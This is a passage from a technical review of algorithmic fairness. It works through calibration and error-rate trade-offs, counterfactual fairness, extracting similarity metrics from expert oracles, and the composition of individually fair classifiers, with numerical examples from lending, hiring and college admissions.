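It does hold when predictive value replaces accuracy, and a tolerance then helps less. With equal error rates and base rates of 50% and 30%, predictive values come within 5 points of each other only if flags are right about 96% of the time in the first group and 91% in the second. In their experiments, Bell and Bynum found more suitable models when an institution could flag only a few people. One reason is that the institution flags the surest cases first, so predictive values are high. Another is that a rule that flags hardly anyone has nearly equal error rates, however poor it is. These calculations show only which combinations are arithmetically consistent, and an institution's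 records may be too poor to reach any useful ones.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by measuring disparity as a ratio. Camp assumes that a score is calibrated in Chouldechova's sense, that higher scores go with higher outcome rates, and that the higher the score, the more common it is in group 1 relative to group 2. The last condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which holds for the COMPAS scores of black and white defendants. Under these assumptions, at every cutoff that flags some but not all people, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Calibration therefore conflicts separately with equal selection rates, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The method of Pleiss and colleagues avoids this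 only because it concentrates one group's scores at that group's base rate, which violates the property.

Camp also proves that at least one of two ratios must be large. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, either group 2's false negative rate is at least 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times group 1's, or group 1's false positive rate is at least 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times group 2's. These bounds do not shrink as the score improves. The gaps in the first table can still shrink because two numbers can approach zero while their ratio stays the same. At ρ = 0.9, people without the outcome score 0.05 on average in group 1 and 0.03 in group 2. The difference is only 0.02, but the ratio is 1.67, the same as at ρ = 0.

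The choice between ratios and differences matters in practice because, according to Camp, some popular fairness software tells users that such ratios must lie between 80% and 125%. With these base rates, an imperfect score that meets Camp's conditions always fails that test on at least one error rate, however small the difference. Than defends ratios, arguing that a small difference can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare, but accepts that ratios mean little once both error rates are negligible.

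Neither measure is a reliable sign of just treatment. Camp describes a county whose police arrest many more black residents for minor offences, which adds low-risk people to the data and evens out the error rates. In the example of the 120 people, suppose police needlessly arrested another 120 people at risk 0.2 in group 1. Both groups would then have the same mix of risks, and so the same error rates, even though nothing else had changed.

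### What parity costs in accuracy

When the risks are known and no fairness constraint applies, the best rule uses one cutoff for everybody. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this for courts that want to maximise public safety. It also shows that under several parity constraints the best rule uses cutoffs that differ by race. A court that wants parity must therefore release some people it considers riskier than others it detains. Reich and Vijaykumar add that calibrating the scores does not reduce the need to depart from the most accurate decisions.

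For the 120 people, one can count the mistakes (wrongful flags plus missed cases) that the best rule makes under each constraint:

| Records | No constraint | Equal error rates | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Two kinds of record | 24 | 33 | 36 |
| Missed hearings added | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Better records never increase the number of mistakes in any column, as one would expect from the theorem of Garg and colleagues. But they do not always reduce the extra mistakes that a parity requirement causes, compared with an unconstrained court that has the same records. For demographic parity, the number of extra mistakes goes from 0 to 12, then to 6, and back to 12 as the records improve. With blank files, there is no accuracy to lose. With perfect prediction, the court knows that 30 people in group 1 and 18 in group 2 have the outcome,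 and it has to misjudge 12 people deliberately to equalise the rates. Better information can eliminate the extra mistakes caused by requiring equal error rates, but not those caused by requiring demographic parity while base rates differ.

A decision rule can satisfy a fairness constraint partially. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study the full frontier between the two goals, which consists of the rules that cannot be improved on one without doing worse on the other. They prove that, for any single measure of group fairness based on people's average benefit, every rule on the frontier applies a separate risk cutoff to each group. They do this by taking any other kind of rule and shifting some chance of selection from one risk level to another within a group, so that the group's average benefit stays the same while the decision-maker gains.

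Sometimes the best rule selects people below the cutoff. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. In their simulated population, the rule that makes the groups' average benefit nearly equal with the least loss denies treatment to the patients in one group who are most likely to be ill. Average benefit alone does not show whether the gap closed this way or because the other group was helped, so an institution that optimises for it needs to check how the gap closed.

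Removing group membership from the data does not prevent separate cutoffs. Wilms and Heitz examined how an existing algorithm performed on census incomes without access to the protected attribute. When it had to reduce the difference in selection rates, it approximated two different cutoffs, apparently by using features correlated with the group. It was also less accurate than the frontier allowed. Finding the frontier requires only the distribution of risks in each group, so an auditor could use it to judge whether a lender had a less discriminatory option. But the frontier, like the accuracy limit that Wang and colleagues estimated, holds only for one set of features.

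Equalizing error rates can raise the overall error rate even when base rates are the same, if one group is harder to predict. Than considers the ratio ε of the error rate outside a subgroup to the error rate inside it. If e is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve inside the subgroup, the overall error rate is at least εe when ε is at most 1, and at least (1 − p)εe when ε is larger, where p is the subgroup's share of the population. Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of loan applicants, and the best rule is wrong about 20% of them and 5% of the others. The overall error rate is 6.5%. Equal error rates would raise it to at least 20%, because the lender cannot do better inside the subgroup and must do worse outside it. If the subgroup is no harder to predict than everyone else, equal error rates need not raise the overall rate, so Than's conclusion that every rule is "either bad or unfair"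 is too strong.

Than also argues that strict fairness in this sense can require exponentially more data. The argument relies on a lower bound of c(1 − p)/4 on a learning method's worst-case expected error rate, where c is the small constant that keeps the ratio from growing without limit. But the error rate does not depend on c, and the bound holds for every c up to 1, so the worst-case error rate is at least (1 − p)/4 for any amount of data, whether or not anyone asks for fairness. Learning is hard here because nothing is assumed about the population, and the bound does not show that fairness makes it harder.

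The final result in Than applies the first bound to a limited class of models, with e now the lowest error rate any model in the class achieves in the subgroup. A lender that uses a simple formula may find that no version of it fits the subgroup well, even with unlimited clean data. Switching to a model flexible enough to fit both groups removes this part of the error, but not the uncertainty that remains once every available feature is in use.

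## Extracting a similarity metric from a judge of fairness

The hard part of individual fairness is defining the similarity metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) points out that even a seemingly objective metric for lending, the difference between two credit scores, may encode past discrimination. Correcting it could require sociologists, legal scholars and lending specialists. In a large population, nobody could write down the distance between every pair of people.

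An institution might hope to avoid this work by relying on an expert who recognises fair classifiers on sight, like the one Dwork and colleagues describe in *Abstracting Fairness*.

### Replacing the metric with a causal model

Their work grew out of a definition that seems to need no metric. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols,

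P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the group and X is the rest of the record. A causal model, which specifies how each fact about a person affects the others, takes the place of the metric. To find out what would have happened, an analyst infers the person's background factors from the record, changes the group, and recomputes everything that the group affects.

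One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a person's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to that race. A member who scores 5 has an aggressiveness of 3, and would have scored 3 if they had belonged to another race. An insurer that sets prices by liking for red charges this person more than it would have if they had belonged to another race, so its rule is unfair even though it never uses race. A rule that subtracts the 2 points is fair, but it has to use race.

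More generally, any prediction based only on facts that a person's group membership does not affect is counterfactually fair. The record may not contain such facts. Kusner and colleagues studied data on 21,790 American law students and believed that race and sex affected every recorded grade and test score. They therefore inferred a hidden quality, "knowledge", and used it to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features. A model with stronger causal assumptions had a typical error of 0.918.

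Data cannot settle which assumptions are right. Suppose half of each group own a home, and a bank lends only to owners. In one causal model, a person's group has no effect on whether they own a home. In another, changing a person's group would always change whether they own one. Both models fit the same data, and would do so even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random. The bank's rule is perfectly fair under the first model, but under the second, every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been in the other group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) notes that the probability of such a change usually cannot be determined even when the true causal diagram is known, and computes bounds instead. For this bank, the share of applicants whose decision would change could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

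*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes explicit that counterfactual fairness is relative to the true causal model, but an analyst has only a fitted model, which may not resemble it. A lender that wants to disadvantage one race could exploit this gap by basing its rule on postcodes and submitting a causal model in which race has no effect on where people live. The rule would then pass the counterfactual fairness test. To catch such cases, Dwork and colleagues imagine an expert who judges the model and the classifier together.

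### Questioning the expert

They use "context" to mean whatever a definition of fairness needs besides the classifier, such as the causal model. A context and a classifier form a valid pair if together they satisfy the definition, as the lender's rule and its contrived model do. The expert, called a strong oracle, accepts or rejects each valid pair and always gives the same answer for the same pair. The oracle's set of fair classifiers, T, contains every classifier that the oracle accepts in at least one context.

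In their first theorem, Dwork and colleagues prove that a procedure can recover all of T by querying the oracle. The theorem requires a boundedness condition, namely that all possible contexts can be listed in a time that depends only on the number of people. Causal models of limited size meet this condition. The procedure forms every possible classifier, combines it with every context, and queries the oracle about each valid pair. Dwork and colleagues describe the contribution as conceptual, since exhaustive search is an obvious method once the problem is framed this way.

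Each classifier in T defines a crude similarity metric, in which people who get the same decision are at distance 0 and people who get different decisions are at distance 1. Suppose T contains the rule that flags the 40 people at risk 0.8 and none of the 80 at 0.2. Under the resulting metric, the people at 0.8 are at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from everyone at 0.2. The metric does not specify which group to flag, so the opposite rule, which flags only the people at 0.2, is also individually fair under it.

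For intermediate distances, Dwork and colleagues suggest querying several oracles with different tolerances and combining the results. The combination can only approximate the true metric. If three people have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.4, the second person is similar to both of the others, but they are not similar to each other, so no division into two sides can represent these similarities.

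### Oracles that make mistakes

A weak oracle accepts every classifier that a corresponding strong oracle accepts, and rejects any classifier that is further than δ from every member of T. Its answers on all other classifiers may be arbitrary.

The Hamming distance between two classifiers is the number of people they treat differently. Extraction is easy if the members of T are more than 4δ apart by this measure. With a tolerance of δ = 5 people, any two members must differ on more than 20. Two accepted classifiers that are close to the same member differ on at most 10 people, and two that are close to different members differ on more than 10. The accepted classifiers therefore form separate clusters, and any classifier from a cluster differs from that cluster's fair classifier on at most 5 people.

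The other measure requires less knowledge from the oracle, who may know which people deserve the same treatment but not what that treatment should be. The transportation cost from a fair classifier t to a candidate c is the fraction of all pairs of people that t treats alike and c treats differently. Suppose t flags 500 of 1,000 people. A candidate that flags nobody splits no pairs, so the cost from t to this candidate is 0. In the other direction the cost is about 0.5, because t splits 500 × 500 of the 499,500 pairs. The cost from t to a classifier that reverses all of its decisions is also 0, so at best one can recover the two groups into which t divides people, but not which group t flags.

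The main algorithm, Sharp Extraction, works as follows for 1,000 people and δ = 0.02:

1. It lists every classifier that the oracle accepts and discards those with 200 people or fewer on one side, because a nearly uniform rule is close to every member of T.
2. It compares the remaining candidates in pairs. Two candidates belong together if each side of one lies on a single side of the other, with at most 200 exceptions. It then separates each cluster from its reversals.
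3. It merges candidates within a cluster by flagging everyone whom either of them flags, and keeps a candidate only if merging it with any other gives a classifier that is also in the cluster. Merging all the survivors flags everyone whom the fair classifier flags and a few others, so anyone still unflagged must belong on the unflagged side.
4. It repeats this with the sides exchanged, to find people who must belong on the flagged side, and assigns the few who remain arbitrarily.

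If a side contains a share τ of the n people, the number it fails to place is at most

n × (τ − √(τ² − 2δ)) / 2.

For an even split, the bound is 20.9, so about 21 of the 500 people on each side may be misplaced. The bound follows from counting pairs. Moving *a* people out of a side of 500 splits *a*(500 − *a*) pairs, and a tolerance of 0.02 allows about 10,000 split pairs. Moving 20 people splits 9,600, and moving 21 splits 10,059.

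The theorem relies on three assumptions. First, when δ is 0.02, every non-uniform member of T must have more than 400 people on each side. Second, if the oracle considers a division fair in only one direction, it must reject the reversed classifier and any classifier close to it. Third, when any two members of T that are not reversals of each other are used to sort people into four cells by their two decisions, at most one cell may be empty, and every non-empty cell must contain more than 400 people.

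Three such cells would need more than 1,200 people, so at this tolerance the oracle can recognise only one division as fair. To allow two fair divisions, δ must be below 1/72, or about 1.4%. At any useful tolerance, the assumption also excludes an oracle who thinks it equally fair to admit the best 500 applicants or the best 501. Dwork and colleagues do not know whether they can relax the assumption.

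The third step of the algorithm seems to require that the oracle accept the merged classifiers, which the definition of a weak oracle does not guarantee. For example, the oracle might accept only the fair classifier and every version of it that swaps one person from each side. No candidate would then pass the third step. A simpler extraction still works, because any candidate that passes the first step misplaces at most 20 of the 1,000 people, unless it is a reversal.

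### What the theorems rule out

The results are negative in that an institution relying on an expert's approval still depends on a rough metric, even if the expert could not describe it. Dwork and colleagues draw the same conclusion about interpretability, which aims to make classifiers understandable enough for a person to reject the unfair ones.

Nobody could carry out the full extraction. There are 2ⁿ yes/no classifiers for n people, which is about 10³⁶ for the 120 people. Asking about each one once, at a billion questions a second, would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. No shortcut exists for an arbitrary oracle, because its answer about one classifier gives no information about the others. A faster procedure would require an assumption about what the oracle considers fair.

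A single accepted classifier is enough to define a crude metric, but that metric contains no information beyond the classifier itself. Dwork and colleagues offer their theorems as evidence for the conjecture that "a metric is always at the heart of fairness". The evidence is fairly weak, since any division of people into two groups, whether fair or unfair, produces such a metric.

An oracle that cares only about demographic parity might accept every classifier that flags exactly 30 people in each group of 60. The set T of classifiers it accepts would have about 10³⁴ members. Exhaustive questioning would recover them all, and each would supply a metric, but none of these metrics would represent what the oracle cares about. Any two people would be alike under some of the metrics and different under others.

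The theorems also cover only classifiers that make definite yes/no decisions. Such a classifier is individually fair only if people who get different decisions are at distance 1. If distance is the difference in risk, the two kinds of people among the 120 are 0.6 apart. An oracle who uses this metric would therefore accept only two definite rules, flagging everyone and flagging nobody. The extracted metric would then put the two kinds at distance 0 instead of 0.6. The lottery that flags people with a probability equal to their score respects the true distance, but the oracle considers only definite rules.

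If a representation is not separating, there may be no metric to extract. Suppose the files on the 120 people show only their group and kind of record, and the oracle accepts only a classifier that flags exactly the 48 people who have the outcome. The files distinguish four sets of people, so only 16 classifiers are possible. The oracle rejects all 16, and the procedure correctly reports that T is empty. A more lenient oracle might accept the rule that flags everyone at 0.8. The resulting metric would treat all 40 people in that set as identical, although 32 have the outcome and 8 do not.

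### Asking about people instead of classifiers

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) needs far fewer questions because she mostly asks the expert to compare people ("is a more like b or like c?"). She asks for only a few numerical distances, since people find it hard to give consistent ones.

The method exploits the fact that a metric can safely underestimate distances, because a classifier that respects the smaller distances also respects the true ones. It chooses one person r as a reference point. By the triangle inequality,

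|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y),

so the difference between two people's distances from r never exceeds the distance between them. The method sorts everyone by distance from r and then asks for numbers at a few points in the order. Sorting 1,000 people takes about 9,000 comparisons.

The underestimates can be severe. If r has a risk of 0.5, people at 0.2 and 0.8 are both 0.3 away from r. The estimated distance between them is 0 instead of 0.6, so a classifier would have to treat them identically. Adding reference people reduces this problem.

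Ilvento also assumes that the expert is consistent and that all experts agree. Extending the metric to new people requires an algorithm that can learn who is close to r from the recorded features. Ilvento acknowledges that the features may not capture what the expert responds to. She considers such a failure useful because it may show that fair decisions in that setting will always need human oversight.

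Kim and colleagues start from noisy distances for a random sample of pairs of individuals. If the metric can take any form, no small sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so they require it only on average. They choose a collection of sets of pairs, and within each set the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by no more than a small constant. They call this requirement "metric multifairness".

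If the collection compares only whole racial groups with different average credit records, a lender could treat unqualified members of one group better than qualified members of the other. A richer collection prevents this but requires more data, because the necessary sample grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. Kim and colleagues prove that with substantially fewer samples, an algorithm that meets the condition must make nearly useless predictions. They also show that no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal predictions for every collection if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which most cryptography presupposes).

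*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) avoids numerical distances because, it argues, experts can hardly judge how similar two people are. It asks them only which people are equally deserving. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) also lets people answer that one person should be treated at least as well as another. No metric can express this, because distance is the same in both directions. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another. The algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that respects them to within a chosen tolerance.

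This counts against the conjecture that fairness always rests on a metric. However, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) is closer to the view of Dwork and colleagues. It argues that methods that rely on someone to detect violations can be seen as learning and enforcing a metric at the same time.

People also disagree about who is similar. Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 students 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should be treated equally. The students' ideas of fairness varied greatly, as did the amount of accuracy lost by respecting them. A small fraction of the answers caused most of that loss. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) investigates one possible source of disagreement, which is whether people compare a feature's total value or its change over time. Two defendants with the same number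 of past arrests may seem quite different if one's arrests were all years ago and the other's are all recent.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a metric from the judgments of 20 people who said they had served on juries. Each person rated 200 defendants' risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant each defendant bail. The learned metrics predicted the ratings slightly better than ordinary geometric distance between the records did. They were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's.

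These ratings probably do not measure fairness. Wang and colleagues asked participants how likely each defendant was to commit another crime and paid a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, which rewarded accurate prediction. The participants also set very different standards. One participant granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while others granted it to none. Ilvento suggests that experts who disagree this strongly should discuss the cases, but leaves open who should be chosen as an expert.

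## Individual fairness in conflict with quotas and in combined systems

Finding a similarity metric is hard, but Dwork and Ilvento assume that an institution already has one that is complete and correct. Individual fairness can still be difficult to achieve if the institution must also meet a group requirement, such as demographic parity or a quota, or if it is one part of a larger system whose other parts are fair by their own metrics.

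### When individual fairness brings demographic parity

An individually fair rule can favour one group only as far as the groups differ under the metric. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues measure this difference by the earthmover distance. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The work of moving part of a pile is that part's share of the pile times the distance it travels.

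Among the 120 people, half of group 1 and a sixth of group 2 are at risk 0.8, and everyone else is at 0.2. If the distance between two people is the difference in their risks, turning group 1's risk distribution into group 2's means moving a third of group 1 a distance of 0.6, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce. The gap can't be larger because the move pairs up members of the two groups, and an individually fair rule gives the two people in each pair chances of selection that differ by at most the distance between them. The groups' selection rates therefore differ by at most the average distance. The lottery that selects each person with a probability equal to their risk reaches this limit, selecting 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

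Individual fairness guarantees approximate demographic parity exactly when the earthmover distance between the groups is small. If the distance between two people is the difference in their risk, the earthmover distance is at least the difference in base rates, because a lottery that selects each person with probability equal to their risk is individually fair and selects each group at its base rate. Individual fairness under this metric therefore does not guarantee parity when base rates differ.

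### What each criterion allows on its own

Demographic parity alone permits treatment that Dwork and colleagues consider blatantly unfair. A firm can interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit without trying to invite the strongest ones. It can also choose weak candidates on purpose, so that their failure seems to justify turning the group away later. An organisation can cause similar harm through ignorance. Suppose the most talented members of one group tend to study engineering, while those of another study finance. An organisation that recruits only from finance, at equal rates, gets the best people from one group and less talented people from the other. An advertiser can also show an ad to equal shares of two groups, but select people likely to want the product from one group and people unlikely to want it from the other.

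Individual fairness alone permits discrimination that is just as bad. For example, the metric might sort 1,000 people, 100 of them in a protected group, into two clusters that are far apart in creditworthiness. The weaker cluster contains 90 of the 100 protected people and 90 of the other 900. A lender who wants to avoid the protected group can send everyone in the weaker cluster a hostile message instead of an ordinary loan offer. The lender treats similar people alike, yet drives away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

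Requiring both criteria rules out these abuses at a high price. If people in the same cluster are identical under the metric, they must all have the same chance of seeing the lender's best offer. Call this chance a in the weaker cluster and b in the stronger one. Parity then requires

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

which holds only if a = b. The two criteria are compatible here, but only if the lender ignores creditworthiness altogether.

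Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and individual fairness within each group but relaxes individual fairness between groups. The method matches each member of the protected group with members of the other group, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and then gives each protected member the average treatment of their matches.

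Suppose the 120 people are job applicants, the outcome is doing well in the job, and group 2 is the protected group. The firm interviews each member of group 1 with a probability equal to their chance of doing well. Members of group 2 with a 0.8 chance of doing well match with members of group 1 who have the same chance. Because the matches must cover all of group 1 evenly, members of group 2 at 0.2 match with members of group 1 at 0.8 in 40% of cases, so their chance of an interview is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Both groups have an interview rate of 50%, but an applicant at 0.2 in group 1 has less than half the chance of an interview that an equally qualified applicant in group 2 has.

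### A quota for a small group

Some quotas make individual fairness impossible. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, half of the people chosen must come from a group one fifth the size of the other. Suppose a college has 100 places, with 50 applicants from group A and 250 from group B. Each member of A has five equally qualified counterparts in B, at distance 0. To meet the quota, the college must admit all 50 members of A. That leaves 50 places for the 250 members of B, whose average chance is 1/5. At least one of them has a chance of 1/5 or less, while that person's counterpart in A is certain to get in. Their chances differ by at least 4/5, but individual fairness requires equal chances for people at distance 0.

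The gap is this large only because the college has twice as many places as group A has members. With 10 places, the average chances would be 10% in A and 2% in B, a gap of 8 points, although the ratio would still be five to one. In general, if at least a share p of n places must go to A, the average chances differ by at least

pn/|A| − (1 − p)n/|B|,

where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the groups. No individually fair rule exists if this exceeds the distance between counterparts.

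The quota in the example is much stronger than demographic parity. Group A makes up a sixth of the applicants, so parity would give it a sixth of the places. A lottery among all 300 applicants would satisfy both parity and individual fairness.

Budgets can also create quotas. A college might need a minimum number of students who can pay full fees. Suppose, using figures from Dwork and Ilvento, that it has 550 places, 100 applicants who can pay and 1,000 who cannot, and that the two groups are similar enough that individual fairness lets their average chances of admission differ by at most 15 percentage points. The college can then admit at most 63 paying students, about 11% of the class. If it needs 15%, it cannot meet the target in an individually fair way, even though it has enough paying applicants.

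### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle and only seem to because people apply the measures bluntly. Egalitarian theories can motivate both. Luck egalitarianism, for example, holds that what people receive should not depend on luck. In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Binns argues that removing luck also implies consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The right measure then depends on where the unfairness comes from in each setting. The *Field Guide* goes further and concludes that the ideas behind the two kinds of fairness are "actually the same", which does not follow from their being compatible.

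Part of *Fairness Through Awareness* supports Binns. Dwork and colleagues suggest that if unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped, it may be right to compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group, even if their scores differ. Some college admissions offices similarly add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Adjusting the metric this way can make the earthmover distance between the groups small, and individual fairness then implies near-parity.

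However, this removes the conflict by changing the metric, which the theorems assume is already correct. If the metric correctly measures how the 1,000 borrowers differ in creditworthiness, adjusting it would introduce an error. Someone may still want equal rates for another reason, perhaps to stop a hostile lender from driving a group away. To equalize the rates, a lender must then either ignore creditworthiness or treat similar people differently.

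The college's quota is weaker evidence against Binns, since few egalitarians would reserve half the places for a sixth of the applicants when all are equally able. But a college that needs the quota to balance its budget faces the conflict whether or not anyone defends the quota as fair. Binns gives good reason to think that the motives for the two criteria can agree, but a given quota can still be incompatible with a given metric.

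### Fair advertisers that compete

As mentioned earlier, fair advertisers can form an unfair system when they compete, even without a quota. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so that their distance for the job advert is 0, and the employer bids to show the advert to each of them with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2. This is fair by the seller's own metric if the two differ by at least 0.4 as customers. The page has room for one advert, and the seller always outbids the employer. A person sees the job advert only if the employer bids and the seller does not:

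- First person: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2
- Second person: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

The second person is twice as likely to see the advert, although neither company has broken its own standard of fairness.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that some fair classifiers fail in this way for any two tasks whose metrics include distances strictly between 0 and 1, whatever rule decides who wins when both companies bid. Combining fair classifiers therefore does not guarantee a fair system, but it can still produce one. For example, if the seller had bid for both people equally often, the job advert would have reached them equally often too.

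Better predictions resolve the conflict between calibration and balance, but they do not solve this problem. Suppose the seller knows for certain that only the first person will buy, and the employer knows that both people are qualified and always bids for them. The first person then never sees the job advert, and the second always does.

Dwork and Ilvento think such failures are common. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advert meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because advertisers compete harder for some audiences. They also warn that an employer that wants to hire men for a technical job could exploit this effect by heavily advertising a different job to women, so that they never see the technical one.

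Correcting the totals for each group may hide unfairness within a group. Suppose sellers of household goods bid the most to advertise to new mothers, and an employer notices that too few women see its job advert. If the employer raises its bids for all women, its advert will reach more women who are not mothers, but the sellers will still outbid it for those who are. Men and women may then see the advert at equal rates even though mothers rarely see it. The employer may be unable to detect this because it may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

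The random choice of task described earlier, which Dwork and Ilvento call RandomizeThenClassify, restores fairness because the probability of choosing each task is the same for everyone. If the page picks each company half the time, both people see the job advert with probability 0.25. The companies do not need to coordinate, but an advert appears only 45% of the time, down from an average of 70%.

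Another remedy is to adjust the losing bidder's classifier. The employer could always bid for the first person and still bid for the second with probability 0.5. Both would then see the job advert with probability 0.4, and the page would show an advert 80% of the time. The employer's bids look unfair in isolation but make the system fair. But the employer must know how often the seller bids for each person to set them.

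### Applying more than once

Composition can also fail when every institution uses the same metric. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart under the metric, and a college admits one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.4. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The gap is now 0.11, more than the 0.1 the metric allows.

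If two students have chances p and q of admission to each college, applying to two colleges turns a gap of p − q into (p − q)(2 − p − q), so the gap grows whenever p + q is less than 1. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, the students have chances of 0.5 and 0.01, and the gap rises from 0.49 to 0.73. With many applications, the gap eventually shrinks because both students become almost certain to get in somewhere. For chances of 0.5 and 0.1, it takes nine applications for the gap to fall below its original size, and many students apply to fewer colleges than that.

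Dwork and Ilvento also prove that if a set of colleges is fair as a whole and gives every student at least an even chance of getting in somewhere, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair. The result assumes that everyone applies to the same colleges. If two identical students each have a chance of 0.5 at every college, but one can afford only one application and the other can afford two, their chances of getting in somewhere are 0.5 and 0.75.

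In some combined systems, a person must succeed at every stage. Suppose a university admits ten students with equal academic records, two of whom can pay their own way. The financial aid office offers full aid to everyone with the same probability p. The admissions and financial aid offices each treat the ten students identically, yet two can certainly attend and the other eight only with probability p.

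Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, shows that some of these failures come from measuring unfairness as a difference. Suppose the metric instead limits the ratio between two people's chances, so that

P(x) ≤ P(y) × e^d(x, y).

The chance of at least one acceptance then stays fair under the largest of the colleges' metrics, and the chance of passing every stage stays fair under their sum. For the students with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.17 when they need only one acceptance out of two, and rises to 1.56 when they need both. The result applies only to the ratio between chances of acceptance. The students' chances of rejection are 0.5 and 0.6 at one college but 0.25 and 0.36 at both, so the ratio between chances of rejection rises from 1.2 to 1.44.

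### Choosing a fixed number of people

An institution with a fixed number of places cannot decide about each person separately, because each acceptance leaves fewer places for the others. Dwork and Ilvento offer two fair methods. PermuteThenClassify shuffles the applicants and runs an individually fair classifier on each in turn until the places are full. If the number of applicants left equals the number of places left, it accepts them all. WeightedSampling picks a group of the right size at random, with each possible group's probability proportional to the sum of its members' chances of being accepted by the classifier.

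PermuteThenClassify works poorly if the classifier accepts too few people, because the last applicants in line then get in regardless of merit. Dwork and Ilvento expect WeightedSampling usually to choose better people but to need heavy computation. The example of the 120 people suggests otherwise on both points. Suppose a firm has 20 places, and its classifier accepts people with a probability equal to their chance of doing well in the job. PermuteThenClassify then fills about 13 of the places from the 40 applicants whose chance is 0.8. WeightedSampling fills about 7 from that group, hardly more than a random draw would.

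This is because WeightedSampling gives the same result as choosing one person in proportion to their chance under the classifier and filling the other 19 places at random. This shortcut also avoids the heavy computation. Neither method is optimal here, since the metric would allow the firm to draw all 20 at random from the 40 stronger applicants.

### Hiring followed by promotion

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study what happens after such a selection, when a later decision depends on who else was chosen. Suppose a company divides 100 candidates into ten teams of ten and hires one team at random. It later promotes the whole team if it secretly favours that team, and nobody otherwise. Each stage would pass an audit, because every candidate has a 10% chance of being hired and the company treats members of the same team alike. But once hired, members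 of the favoured team are certain of promotion and everyone else has no chance, however similar the candidates are.

In a more realistic case, the company promotes each team's best performer. If it always puts minority employees on a team with a stronger colleague from the majority, they will rarely be promoted. The company may intend this harm, or it may only want to give minority employees mentors.

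How unfair such a system looks depends on which people one compares. The chance of promotion differs between the favoured team and the others by 10 percentage points among all 100 candidates, but by 100 points among those hired. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan think the comparison among those hired matters most when promotion comes long after hiring. Equal average chances of promotion may not be enough for fairness either, because one employee may know on joining that promotion is certain or impossible, while an equally qualified colleague has a 70% chance whatever happens.

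A company could design hiring and promotion as a single system, but it would then have to revise its hiring whenever it changed its pay policy. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan look for robust selection methods, which remain fair under every later scoring rule in a permitted family. In one such family, an outsider who replaces a similar team member receives a similar score. PermuteThenClassify is robust for this family when fairness is measured across all candidates. To ensure fairness among those hired as well, the company can run a fair classifier on everyone, draw the team at random from those accepted, and start again if too few are accepted.

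These methods choose people almost independently, so they cannot ensure a balanced team of engineers and designers, for example. A second family allows more structure, because its scoring rules depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team. The company can first decide how many people to take from each level, then use any fair method to choose within the levels. However, it must hire similar proportions from levels that are close under the metric.

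Robustness also limits what managers may do later. They cannot switch to equal bonuses just because they dislike the person who would have earned the largest bonus. For some families of scoring rules, no robust selection method exists.

### Choosing people as they arrive

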